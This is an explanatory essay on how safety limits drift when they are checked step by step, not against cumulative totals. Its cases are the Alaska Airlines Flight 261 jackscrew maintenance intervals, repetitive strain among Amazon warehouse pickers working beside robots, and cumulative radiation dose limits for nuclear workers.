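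On Flight 261, about 90% of the thread thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off. The tailplane jammed during the climb. More than two hours later, when the captain tried the trim motor again, the jam released and the aircraft dived. The pilots regained control, but about ten minutes later the aircraft dived again and they could not recover.

Airlines monitor the wear by measuring end play, the distance the screw can move up and down inside the nut. Mechanics pull the tailplane down with a tool called a restraining fixture and read the movement on a dial gauge. A new assembly has 0.003 to 0.010 inches of end play, and mechanics must replace it if the reading exceeds 0.040 inches.

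### How the intervals grew

Alaska tied both tasks to its scheduled maintenance visits. A checks are short and frequent, C checks are long and come about once a year, and B checks fall in between. When the airline changed the interval between visits, the interval between the tasks tied to them changed too. The NTSB reconstructed the history of the lubrication interval from the airline's records.

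| Date | Lubrication due | Flight hours | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Every second B check | 700 | | Initial programme |
| March 1987 | Every B check | 500 | −29% | B checks moved from 350 to 500 hours |
| July 1988 | Every eighth A check | 1,000 | +100% | Alaska abolished B checks; supporting evidence unknown |
| February 1991 | Every eighth A check | 1,200 | +20% | A checks moved from 125 to 150 hours; supporting evidence unknown |
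| December 1994 | Every eighth A check | 1,600 | +33% | A checks moved from 150 to 200 hours; supporting evidence unknown |
| July 1996 | Every 8 months | about 2,550 | +59% | The manufacturer now recommended 3,600 hours |

The interval for the end play check grew in fewer steps.

| Date | End play check due | Flight hours | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Every second C check | 5,000 | | Initial programme |
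| July 1988 | Every 26 months | about 6,400 | +28% | C checks moved to 13 months; supporting evidence unknown |
| April 1996 | Every 30 months | about 9,550 | +49% | C checks moved to 15 months, on the maintenance histories of five aircraft |

By 1996 the lubrication interval was 5.1 times as long as in 1987, although the largest single step had only doubled it. Measured from 1985, the ratio is 3.6. The end play interval grew to 1.9 times its first length, and its largest step was a factor of 1.5. (The NTSB's text puts this total increase at almost 200%, but its own hours give 91%.)

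Some of the growth happened without any decision about maintenance, because Alaska was flying its aircraft more. In 1988, 26 months amounted to about 6,400 flight hours, or 246 a month. By 1996 the average was about 318 a month, so even an unchanged 26-month interval would have grown to nearly 8,300 hours. The threads wear with use, and the 1996 extension lengthened the interval by 15% in months but 49% in flight hours. Alaska was the only US airline that set calendar intervals for these two tasks without a limit in flight hours.

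The NTSB concluded that insufficient lubrication caused the wear, and it listed both extended intervals and the FAA's approval of them as contributing factors. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* also blamed poor lubrication and the airline's longer interval between end play checks. Carol Carmody, the NTSB's acting chairwoman, said the FAA had "failed miserably", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002).

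### Why reviewing each step sets no ceiling

Under a programme that the FAA authorised in 1995, Alaska needed the agency's approval to lengthen a periodic check by more than 10% of its present interval. For a smaller increase, the airline only had to have supporting data ready if the FAA asked. If T₀ is the first interval and each step may add a fraction r, then after n steps

Tₙ ≤ (1 + r)ⁿ T₀.

The right-hand side has no upper limit as n grows. With r at 10%, eight steps more than double the interval and seventeen multiply it by five. Taking logarithms turns the growth into a sum:

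ln(Tₙ/T₀) = ln(T₁/T₀) + ln(T₂/T₁) + … + ln(Tₙ/Tₙ₋₁).

A reviewer who compares each new interval only with the previous one is a reactive guard, because that comparison measures the latest change but not the total increase. The total falls only if somebody shortens the interval, as Alaska did in 1987.

Alaska's extensions were all larger than 10%, so the 10% exemption does not explain them. But a full review has the same weakness if the reviewer judges the new interval only against the present one. Comparing each new interval with a fixed baseline removes this weakness, regardless of the number of steps. The rule becomes Tₙ ≤ cT₀, where c is the largest multiple of the baseline interval T₀ allowed without a new engineering analysis. With the 1987 interval of 500 hours as the baseline and c = 2, the 1991 extension to 1,200 hours would have required a new analysis, even though it was the smallest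 extension.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of c. The manufacturer called for lubrication every 300 to 350 hours in its original 1964 document, and every 600 to 900 hours in its first maintenance plan for airlines. Doubling 350 gives a limit of 700 hours, which Alaska passed in 1988, while doubling 900 gives a limit of 1,800, which it didn't pass until 1996.

The baseline used to judge longer intervals also has to stay fixed. In 1996 the manufacturer raised its recommended lubrication interval to 3,600 hours, more than ten times the original figure. The industry group behind the change did not consider the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours. No one consulted Boeing's design engineers, who did not know about the new interval. The FAA inspector accepted Alaska's interval of 2,550 hours because it looked cautious compared with 3,600.

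After the accident, the NTSB recommended that maintenance intervals for critical parts take account of the original designers' assumptions, rest on adequate technical data, and leave a margin for tasks that mechanics miss or do badly. A new aircraft model can also reset the baseline, less obviously, by starting with a longer interval than an older model has for essentially the same part and task. The NTSB said the FAA should treat such an interval as an extension.

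### The wear reading of September 1997

Mechanics last measured the accident aircraft's end play in September 1997, when it had flown 17,699 hours. On 27 September they read 0.040 inches, the permitted limit, and the inspector wrote an order to replace the nut. Alaska had no spare in stock, and the shift handover notes described the planned departure as doubtful. On 30 September a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the order, because 0.040 was within the limit, and asked for a recheck. Five repeat measurements gave 0.033 inches. The aircraft left the hangar on 2 October.

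Repeating a measurement averages out random error but not error caused by the tool. The NTSB concluded that Alaska had made its own restraining fixture and that the fixture did not meet Boeing's specifications. Alaska maintained that the manufacturer had made it. In tests, similar fixtures sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inches too low, but the NTSB could not determine whether Alaska's fixture had affected the reading. The method was unreliable even with the right tool. In data from 1,493 aircraft, successive readings on the same aircraft correlated at only 0.55 and 0.42, and errors could reach 0.030 inches in either direction.

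Even the lower reading, 0.033 inches after 17,699 hours, exceeded the 0.0265 inches of end play that the designers had expected after 30,000 hours. Normal wear of 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours would have taken the nut to about 0.043 inches, past the limit, by the next check 9,550 hours later. The limit took no account of how long the nut would have to last. The inspector who had ordered the replacement made this point to investigators, asking how much further the nut could go, "especially if you got another two years before you're going to check it again".

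The manufacturer's overhaul manual had a better rule for a similar case. If a workshop returned an overhauled jackscrew with end play between 0.034 and 0.039 inches, the airline had to check it every 1,000 hours. But the workshop did not have to tell the airline the reading, so the airline might not know the rule applied.

The nut wore much faster than normal. End play grew from 0.033 to an estimated 0.133 inches in nearly 9,000 hours. The NTSB gives the average rate as 0.012 inches per 1,000 hours, although these rounded figures come closer to 0.011. The NTSB calculated that worn threads start to slide over the screw at about 0.093 inches. The table uses that figure to show how long a nut at the permitted limit has before its threads start to slide, and how often mechanics would have to measure it to have two chances to find the problem.

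| Wear rate, inches per 1,000 hours | Hours from 0.040 to 0.093 inches | Longest interval that gives two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (expected) | 53,000 | 26,500 |
| 0.0057 (a DC-9 reported in 1990) | 9,300 | 4,650 |
| 0.012 (Flight 261) | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 0.015 (a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, 2000) | 3,500 | 1,750 |

Alaska's 9,550-hour interval was short enough for normal wear but too long for every abnormal case in the table. After the crash, the FAA required lubrication every 650 hours and an end play check every 2,000 hours. The NTSB doubted that 2,000 hours was short enough, because grit in the grease had worn the Hawaiian Airlines nut faster than the nut on Flight 261.

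A trend monitor would have had little data. Until July 2000, airlines did not have to record end play readings within the limits, and nobody measured this nut between the 1997 check and the crash. Checks every 2,000 hours would have produced four readings in that time. At the average rate, end play would have risen by about 0.024 inches between readings, so the upward trend should have been visible despite the measurement error.

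### Two explanations of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a general account of such changes in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily practice as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers steer away from bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push practice towards the safety boundary, which is harder to see than the other two. Layers of protection can hide this movement, because when people weaken one layer, the others still prevent an accident and the change appears harmless.

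Boeing estimated that the lubrication job took 4.5 person-hours, but the mechanic who did it last, in September 1999, thought it took about an hour. Mechanics at his base usually worked at night, outdoors, from a lift truck, and had to reach through a small panel where their hands blocked the view. Lubricating less often saved the airline little. For the 34 MD-80s it had in 2000, lengthening the interval from 500 to 2,550 flight hours would save about 940 person-hours a year, roughly half of one mechanic's time. Fewer maintenance visits overall would save far more, which may be why the airline lengthened the intervals for whole groups of tasks together.

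Rasmussen's model is hard to test because nearly every organisation is under pressure to save money and effort, including those that never have an accident. Other US airlines faced similar pressures and kept their maintenance limits in flight hours.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986. Engineers had found hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any such erosion. They analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made the next case of erosion look more normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that the engineers had mostly followed the rules, so she did not blame the disaster on misconduct.

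The manufacturer seems to have handled worn jackscrews in a similar way. In 1967 it reported six assemblies that were wearing five to seven times as fast as expected, and it hardened the screws and introduced the end play limit. In 1984 it reported three more that airlines had replaced before 6,000 hours, blamed poor lubrication and repeated its advice to lubricate every 600 hours. When another nut exceeded the limit after 5,780 hours in 1990, the manufacturer called the case atypical and repeated the advice. In 1996 it recommended lubricating every 3,600 hours instead.

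Rasmussen's model explains Alaska's longer intervals better than Vaughan's account does. Normalization requires people to notice a deviation and then accept it, and there is little sign that anyone compared the new intervals with the original ones. The 1997 recheck is closer to Vaughan's case, because the lead mechanic followed the written limit and concluded that nobody should have reported a problem.

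### Sound extensions and dangerous ones

Drift of this kind is easy to see once an aircraft has crashed. Investigators start from the failed part and work back through its history, so they have no reason to examine the many other intervals that airlines lengthened without harm. Many of those extensions were sound. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines found in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978) that 89% of the aircraft components they studied would not benefit from a fixed age limit. Overhauling such parts less often saves money and avoids faults that an overhaul might introduce.

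Evidence from Alaska's fleet partly supports the objection. The NTSB concluded that the grease normally lasted the full eight months, because otherwise the jackscrews on the airline's other MD-80s would also have worn quickly. Only three of the airline's jackscrews are known to have done so. In August 2000, Alaska grounded 18 aircraft that mechanics might have checked with the airline's home-made fixtures. All 18 passed when remeasured with Boeing's tool.

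But these results show only that the interval was long enough when mechanics did the lubrication properly. If they miss one lubrication, the grease has to last 1,000 hours on a 500-hour interval and 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour interval. The NTSB concluded that more than one lubrication on the accident aircraft had been missed or done badly. Justifying a longer interval therefore requires evidence about what happens after a missed lubrication as well as after a proper one.

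It also needs evidence about the worst parts, because an average can hide a few that wear dangerously fast. In a survey that the manufacturer reported in 1991, DC-9 operators lubricated every 1,329 hours on average and had wear of 0.0011 inches per 1,000 hours, close to the expected rate. These figures reasonably supported a lubrication interval of around 1,300 hours, but not one of 2,550 or 3,600. They did not show how much wear varied between aircraft, and the manufacturer already knew of nuts that had worn out in under 6,000 hours. If end play checks were further apart than that, such a nut could go from new to worn out between two checks.

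Alaska's evidence for the 1996 end play extension came from five aircraft out of a little over 40. If three aircraft in a fleet of 40 have a hidden problem, five chosen at random will miss all three about two times in three. Alaska's staff reviewed the faults mechanics had reported on the five and therefore kept two other lubrication tasks on shorter intervals, but they did not consider the end play check separately. The NTSB objected that a lack of reported faults is not enough to justify doing a critical task less often. Better evidence would have been the condition of the grease and threads on many aircraft at the end of the existing interval.

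Lengthening one interval at a time would also have been safer. Alaska extended the interval between end play checks in April 1996 and the lubrication interval in July, so it was already measuring wear less often when it began lubricating less often.

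## Repetitive strain: people working beside warehouse robots

Tendons, muscles and spinal discs wear under repeated load. They can heal, but only with enough time between loads. Without it, the worker may develop tendonitis, chronic back pain or another musculoskeletal disorder. In warehouses where robots bring the goods to the workers, people walk less and repeat the same few movements more often. The robots' safety devices don't reduce this strain, because engineers designed them to prevent collisions.

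### What the contact limits count

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), technical specification ISO/TS 15066, gives four ways to make a robot safe to work beside. The robot can stop when someone enters its space, move only when a person guides it by hand, slow down or stop as someone approaches, or limit the force of any contact. The last method requires numerical limits on how hard a robot may press or strike.

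DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists ISO's limits on pressure and force for 29 points on the body in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). A robot may clamp a hand with up to 140 newtons and a forearm with up to 160, and the limits double for a brief knock. ISO requires designers to consider the consequences of "single or repetitive contacts", but the limits stay the same however often contact occurs.

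This follows from the purpose of the limits, which is to keep a collision below the level that causes pain or, in some cases, the first swelling or bruising (DGUV, *Medical/biomechanical requirements*). To refine the thresholds, Behrens and Pliske (2019) pressed a rod against volunteers, or swung a pendulum into them, and slowly raised the load until the volunteer felt slight pain (*Human-Robot Collaboration*). Their plan called for one to five repeats of each test, which is enough to measure when a single contact starts to hurt but not to measure the effect of hundreds of contacts.

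ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot applications, includes most of the 2016 specification and keeps the contact limits in an annex for guidance. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the revision as reaffirming the core practice of 2016, so it probably doesn't add a limit on the number of contacts. ISO began separate work on the thresholds in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body.

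A draft standard for general machinery, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), does take frequency into account. It allows knocks of up to 44 newtons however often they happen, because they stay below the pain limit. It allows knocks of up to 120 newtons only if they can happen to the same person no more than once a day. Designers would classify each contact separately, though, so a person who worked at three machines could receive three of these harder knocks a day. The draft is still unpublished because ISO referred it back to its committee after a vote in 2025.

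Warehouse robots seldom touch the people working beside them. Most of the strain comes from the workers' own reaching, twisting and lifting, which no sensor on the robots measures, so even a perfect count of contacts would miss it.

### The study of 141 Amazon warehouses

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, workers called pickers walk along the shelves and collect the items in each order. In a robotic one, low, wheeled robots drive under the shelving units and carry them to a picker who stands at a workstation.

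*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) compared injuries at Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots, using annual records from 141 centres between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries, which made people miss days of work, were 40% less frequent at the centres with robots, but non-severe injuries were 77% more frequent.

The likely explanation is that robots remove some hazards and concentrate others. They take over heavy lifting and long walks, which cause many of the falls and broken bones, but the remaining work is faster and less varied. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. People in robotic buildings called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than in the older centres. They also reported targets that were in some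 cases two to three times as high, and work so repetitive that some "zone out".

Suppose a picker on foot handles 100 items an hour and one at a workstation handles 250. Even if each reach strains the shoulder the same amount, the total strain over a day is two and a half times as large. Walking between shelves also used to rest the arms, so less of the damage now heals between picks.

Amazon chose which buildings got robots, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment would be. If robotic buildings handled lighter goods, that alone could explain part of the fall in severe injuries. The seasonal pattern is better evidence that pace matters. George Mason University reports that the increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest at busy times such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, when a building's workload changes but its age and layout do not. Busy periods also bring new hires and longer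 shifts, but this happens in traditional buildings too. Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace.

### Which injuries count as serious

Figures from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites the coalition's count of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses in 2019, over 54% more than in its other warehouses.

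Much of the conflict comes from the treatment of people who stay at work on lighter duties after an injury.

| After the injury, the worker | Ravindran and colleagues | Strategic Organizing Center |
|---|---|---|
| misses days of work | Severe | Serious |
| moves to lighter or restricted duties | Non-severe | Serious |
| returns to the normal job after medical treatment | Non-severe | Not serious |

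Suppose traditional warehouses have 100 injuries that the Center would call serious, of which 40 lead to missed work and 60 to lighter duties. If robotic warehouses of the same size had 40% fewer of the first kind and 77% more of the second, they would have 24 and 106. Severe injuries would be 40% lower, but serious injuries would be 30% higher. For serious injuries to be the full 54% higher, only about 20 of the original 100 could have led to missed work. The definitions can therefore explain why one count is lower and the other higher, but other differences probably contribute to the size of the gap, since the Center's figure covers one year and the academic study covers five.

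An employer can also move injuries from one row of the table to another by offering lighter duties to injured workers who would otherwise have stayed at home. The number of recorded severe injuries then falls, even though the workers' tendons are in the same condition.

The dispute also concerns Amazon's overall injury record. In December 2024, the Democratic-led majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee published *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, a report on their 18-month investigation. From Amazon's own injury data, the staff calculated that its warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also found that Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as other companies' warehouse workers in each of the past seven years. The industry average includes Amazon, so the two figures are consistent if Amazon employed roughly half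 of the workers in the data.

Amazon rejected the report. The company says its warehouses are nearly as safe as the industry average and its workers have no quotas. The committee's comparison with the industry is based on injury records and is stronger than its account of working conditions. That account relies heavily on nearly 500 workers who came forward, and they may not be typical. The committee's staff blamed Amazon for this reliance because the company had handed over only 285 documents. Neither Amazon's comparison with the industry nor the committee's isolates the effect of robots.

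Occupational Health & Safety (2026), a trade magazine, cites more general US Department of Labor rates of 5.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 employees in warehouses, 5.9 in e-commerce fulfilment centres and 2.7 across private industry. The last figure matches the official rate for 2021 and 2022, so the data are older than the article. These rates show that warehouse work is unusually hazardous, but they do not separate warehouses that use robots from those that don't.

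All these counts also have a threshold. US employers have to record an injury if it needs more than first aid. A worker who gets ice and a bandage for a sore wrist at the on-site clinic every week may stay out of the record while the wrist gets worse. The Senate HELP Committee's staff argued that Amazon's clinics were slow to refer people to outside doctors, and that this may have kept some injuries out of the official figures.

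### The NIOSH lifting equation

Ergonomists, who study how work affects the body, have tools that do take repetition into account. The best known is the revised lifting equation that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) developed in the early 1990s. It starts with 23 kg, a load that nearly all healthy workers should be able to lift safely under ideal conditions, and reduces it for everything that makes the lift harder:

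RWL = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM.

RWL is the recommended weight limit. Each multiplier is 1 under ideal conditions and smaller otherwise. In order, the multipliers account for the load's distance from the body, its starting height, how far it travels up or down, how much the worker twists, how often and how long the worker lifts, and how good the grip is. The lifting index is the actual weight divided by the RWL. When the index is above 1, the risk of back pain rises for at least some workers.

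The table gives the index for a 12 kg box when everything except frequency and duration is ideal.

| Lifts per minute | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 2 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 1.93 |

At one lift a minute for an hour, the frequency multiplier (FM) is 0.94, so the limit is 21.6 kg and the index is 12/21.6, or 0.56. At six lifts a minute for eight hours, FM is 0.27 and the limit drops to 6.2 kg. A guard that only compared each box's weight with the 23 kg limit would pass all nine combinations in the table.

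The lifting index still does not add up a worker's lifts. Someone who lifts six times a minute for eight hours makes 2,880 lifts, 48 times as many as someone who lifts once a minute for one hour, but the index is only 3.5 times as high. It also covers a single day, so it is the same for a new employee as for one with twenty years in the job. NIOSH based the frequency multipliers on how much lifting people found acceptable and how much energy it took, rather than on how spinal tissue fails. The index does account for recovery, because the one-hour column applies only if the worker then rests or does light work for at least as long as the lifting lasted.

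The equation also fits a robotic workstation poorly, because it applies to two-handed lifting and pickers often take small items with one hand.

### Treating the spine like metal

Gallagher, Sesek and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of an easy-to-use risk assessment tool*, apply the engineering model of metal fatigue to the lower back. Their Lifting Fatigue Failure Tool, or LiFFT, uses the weight of the load, its greatest horizontal distance from the spine and the number of lifts in the day. It calculates the bending load on the back from the first two, then uses that to estimate how hard the vertebrae press together.

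To find how much damage each lift does, the researchers used laboratory tests on sections of spine from dead bodies. The tests squeezed the sections over and over until they failed. The number of cycles to failure, N, fell steeply as the load rose:

N = 902,416 × e^(−0.162s),

where s is the load as a percentage of what would crush the section in one go. At 30% of that strength a section lasts about 7,000 cycles, at 40% about 1,400 and at 50% about 270. Each lift does damage of 1/N, and LiFFT adds up the day's lifts by Miner's rule.

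In the paper's example, a worker lifts a 13 kg load 400 times a day, 40 cm from the spine. The damage per lift is about 0.000011, which gives a daily dose of 0.0043 and an estimated risk of 25%. By the equation above, the damage per lift corresponds to a load of about 14% of the spine's strength. The laboratory tests covered loads of 20% to 70% of strength, so LiFFT extrapolates even for a fairly ordinary box.

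Adding up the damage matters most for jobs that mix different tasks. In another example, a job has five lifting tasks, each with a low or moderate risk, but their combined risk score is 35%. One task causes 56% of the damage, and moving its load closer to the body would cut the overall risk by about ten percent. *Guidance on the Use of the Lifting Fatigue Failure Tool (LiFFT)* includes a similar case in which no group of lifts scores above moderate but the whole job scores 45%.

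According to the guidance, 45% is the probability that the job is high-risk, not the worker's chance of getting hurt. The scale comes from a database of 235 manufacturing jobs. Of these, 111 had at least 12 injuries per 200,000 working hours, and the other 124 had no injuries and no staff turnover in three years. Almost half of the jobs were therefore high-risk, a far larger share than in a typical workplace.

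### How well LiFFT predicts back trouble

In that database, the daily dose explained 92% of the deviance, a measure of how much the outcomes vary. This figure overstates how well the dose predicts outcomes, because Gallagher and colleagues first sorted the jobs into ten groups by dose, which averages out much of the difference between jobs. The database also left out medium-risk jobs, which would have been the hardest to classify.

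A more practical test is to use a daily dose of 0.03 as the cut-off between high and low risk. This correctly cleared 90% of the low-risk jobs but flagged only half of the high-risk ones. In a second database, of 304 car-industry workers who handled materials, the cut-off flagged 16% to 31% of the people with back trouble, depending on how back trouble was defined. The strongest evidence for the tool is that people above the cut-off had clearly higher odds of back trouble under all six definitions. A job above the cut-off therefore probably needs attention, but a job below it could still be harmful.

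Both databases compare people and jobs at about the same time, so they cannot show that the dose came first. Workers whose backs already hurt may have moved to lighter work, which would make the heavy job look safer than it is. The researchers call for studies that follow workers over time.

More detailed measurement is now possible. *A Fatigue Failure Framework* (2025) describes a case study in which factory workers wore motion sensors. The researchers estimated the changing load on the lower spine, split it into separate cycles and added up the damage by the same rule. The total correlated significantly with low back pain.

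For pickers, the arms and shoulders may matter more than the back. *Fatigue Failure Ergonomics Assessment Tools Advance MSD Prevention Strategies*, by Gallagher, Sesek and colleagues, describes two related tools, DUET for the hand and arm and the Shoulder Tool. There is less evidence for these tools. According to Ergoweb, which published the article, the researchers validated both only on the car-industry database.

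### The missing term for repair

The laboratory tests used dead tissue, which doesn't heal. Gallagher and colleagues assume that living spines follow the same relationship between load and cycles to failure, and LiFFT has no term for repair.

The tool's figures suggest that repair is important. At a dose of 0.0043 a day, the damage would reach 1, where Miner's rule predicts failure, after about 233 working days. At the cut-off of 0.03 a day, it would take about 33. Many people do such work for years without their spines failing, so either the body repairs much of the damage or the dose is not a literal measure of it. If the body repaired a fixed fraction of the existing damage each day, the total would stay below 1 at any rate above 0.43% for the lower dose and above 3% for the higher one. A small error in the assumed repair rate could therefore determine whether a job looks safe for a career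 or only for a few months.

LiFFT avoids this problem by relating each day's dose directly to injury records, so the observed risk already includes the effect of whatever repair usually took place in those workers. But the estimate holds only for people who recover about as well as they did, and may be too low for somebody on longer shifts with fewer days off. LiFFT also assigns the same dose to 400 lifts whether they are done in one hour or spread over eight, while the NIOSH equation takes that difference into account.

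The body can also grow stronger under load. Moderate exercise thickens bone and tendon, so a light load may do some good, whereas in LiFFT every lift adds damage. The tool also assumes an average spine, although strength varies from person to person. A load that is 20% of the average spine's strength would be 30% of the strength of a spine a third weaker, and by the equation, each lift would do about five times as much damage to the weaker spine.

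### The limit Amazon did not adopt

According to the Senate HELP Committee's staff, an internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand identified an upper limit on how many repetitions a picker could make before the risk to the back became too high. The study found that workers regularly exceeded this limit and proposed a way to bring them back under it. Amazon declined to adopt it and continued with microbreaks, short pauses that the company had found to have no effect on musculoskeletal disorders.

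Another internal study, Project Soteria, recommended easing the discipline for slow work and changing the rules on time off. Amazon's leadership rejected these recommendations too, and a second team reviewed the findings and attributed the injuries to workers' "frailty". Soteria and the second team disagreed about what causes the injuries, so the rejection does not by itself prove that Amazon knowingly accepted those injuries.

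A repetition limit would need little new equipment. The staff found that Amazon already tracks how many tasks each worker completes per hour, so it could use the same count to warn a supervisor when somebody nears the day's limit. Moving that person to another task would help only if the new task rested the muscles and joints used in the old one. Packing boxes after hours of picking may give the legs a change but not the shoulders. The limit in Project Elderwand was for the back, so a picker could stay under it all day and still strain a wrist.

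## Chronic exposure: radiation and noise at work

Amazon counted each picker's tasks but set no limit on the total. Employers in the nuclear industry, by contrast, must measure each worker's radiation dose, add it up over the year and keep the worker away from radiation once the total reaches a legal limit. Employers in noisy workplaces add up exposure too, but two US agencies use different formulas, and a shift that counts as zero under one can be far over the limit under the other.

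### A record that follows the worker

Ionising radiation, such as X-rays and gamma rays, can break chemical bonds in DNA. Cells repair most of the breaks, but a faulty repair can lead to cancer decades later. Workers cannot feel the exposure, and the dose from a typical working day is far too small to make them ill at the time.

People who work with radiation therefore wear a badge. Many badges contain crystals that trap electrons when radiation hits them. After a month or a quarter, a laboratory heats the crystals, which releases the electrons as they give off light, and the amount of light shows the dose since the last reading. Because the badge adds up exposures, it registers many small ones just as it registers a single large one.

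Adding up radiation doses requires a common unit, because some kinds of radiation do more harm than others and some organs are more sensitive. The gray measures the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue. Multiplying the dose in grays by weights for the type of radiation and the organ gives the effective dose, in sieverts or, in the United States, in rem (100 rem make one sievert). For gamma rays that reach the whole body evenly, one gray gives an effective dose of one sievert. Alpha particles are weighted twenty times as heavily as gamma rays, and a dose to the lungs alone is weighted at 12%.

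Scientists have revised these organ weights several times. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the independent body whose recommendations most countries follow, advises adding old doses to new ones without recalculating the old ones using the new weights. This makes no difference when gamma radiation exposes the whole body evenly, because the weights always add up to 1. It matters more for inhaled material that collects in one organ.

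The US limit of 5 rem a year applies to a worker's total dose across all jobs. A contractor who helps refuel reactors may work for several companies in a year, and each has to find out what dose the contractor has already received. Someone who got 2 rem at one plant and 1.5 at the next has 1.5 left for the year. If the records for a quarter are missing, the new employer must assume that the worker received that quarter's full share, 1.25 rem.

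### From a daily tolerance dose to multi-year totals

Early radiation limits did not cap a worker's cumulative dose. In the mid-1930s, US experts recommended a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen a day (a roentgen of X-rays is close to a rem). They assumed that the body could repair the damage from such a dose as it went along. A daily threshold would have been enough if that had been right, but it allowed a worker to receive 25 roentgens a year and 1,000 in a career.

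Genetic research undermined the assumption. The American biologist Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments suggested that the number of mutations rose with the total dose, even when researchers spread it out over time. By about 1960, US regulators had limited a worker's lifetime dose to 5 rem for every year of age over 18. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced this with an annual limit in 1991.

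| Rule | Limit | Most in one year, rem | Most in 40 years, rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tolerance dose, 1930s | 0.1 roentgen a day | about 25 | about 1,000 |
| US, about 1960 to 1991 | 5 rem × (age − 18), and 3 rem a quarter | 12 | 200 |
| NRC, since 1991 | 5 rem a year | 5 | 200 |
| ICRP, since 1990 | 10 rem in five years, and 5 in any one year | 5 | 80 |

The NRC declined in 1991 to adopt the ICRP's lower dose limit, citing its regulatory experience. In 2012, its staff proposed laying the groundwork for a lower limit, and the commissioners rejected that too.

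Workers usually receive far less radiation than the limit allows, partly because of a second rule. In 1959 the ICRP advised employers to keep doses "as low as practicable", a phrase that later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. ALARA requires employers to reduce doses below the limit where they reasonably can, for instance by adding shielding or having workers rehearse a job on a mock-up before doing it near a reactor.

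### The linear no-threshold assumption

ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, LNT for short. According to LNT, the added risk of cancer is proportional to the total dose, however small:

R = βD.

The NRC uses 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem for β and describes this value as probably cautious. At that rate, forty years at the US limit would add about 10 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer, and forty years at the ICRP's limit would add about 4. Exposing 2,000 people to one rem each would cause one death on average.

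In the recovery equation, LNT corresponds to a ρ of 1, while perfect repair of small doses would make ρ 0 for those doses.

Critics of LNT point out that cells repair broken DNA, and some experiments suggest that a small dose prepares them to handle a later one better. Much of the evidence for LNT also comes from atomic bomb survivors, who received their doses in an instant, while workers receive theirs over decades. Regulators have often allowed for this by assuming that slow exposure does less harm per rem, but how much less is a matter of judgement. Some critics even argue that low doses are beneficial. Petitioners asked the NRC in 2015 to abandon LNT on these grounds, and the agency refused in 2021 because none of the main scientific advisory bodies supported basing regulation on that idea.

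Efficient repair does not by itself imply a threshold. Repair that fails once in a thousand times lowers the slope β, but the relationship between dose and risk is still a straight line through zero. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold would require repair to be totally effective at low doses, or a single track of radiation to be harmless. The NRC also cites a 2020 review that found any threshold was unlikely to be above 1 rem. Even with a threshold that low, workers would still be at risk at doses well within the annual limit.

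Direct evidence is hard to get because cancer is common. About 20% of Americans die of a solid cancer, meaning one outside the blood and lymph systems. A dose of 10 rem would raise that to 20.5%, according to the NRC's coefficient. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 100,000 people with the dose and 100,000 without. The required group size is inversely proportional to the square of the dose, so detecting the effect of 1 rem would take about 10 million people in each group.

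### The INWORKS study

Badge records have made it possible to study slow exposure on close to the necessary scale. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines the records of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. David Richardson and colleagues reported its latest results on solid cancers in a 2023 *BMJ* paper, *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers in France, the United Kingdom, and the United States (INWORKS)*.

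The researchers linked the yearly doses of 309,932 workers to death records and followed the workers for about 35 years on average. During that time, 103,553 died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The researchers compared workers of similar age and background who had different cumulative doses. When calculating a worker's cumulative dose at any point, they left out the previous ten years, because a solid cancer takes years to develop.

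The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. Hardly anyone in the study received a dose near one gray. For a worker with 0.1 gray, or 10 rem, the estimate implies a death rate about 5% higher. If that holds for the rest of the worker's life, the risk of dying from a solid cancer rises from 20% to about 21%. By this rough calculation, the increase is twice what the NRC's coefficient gives, although the low end of the interval comes close to the NRC's figure.

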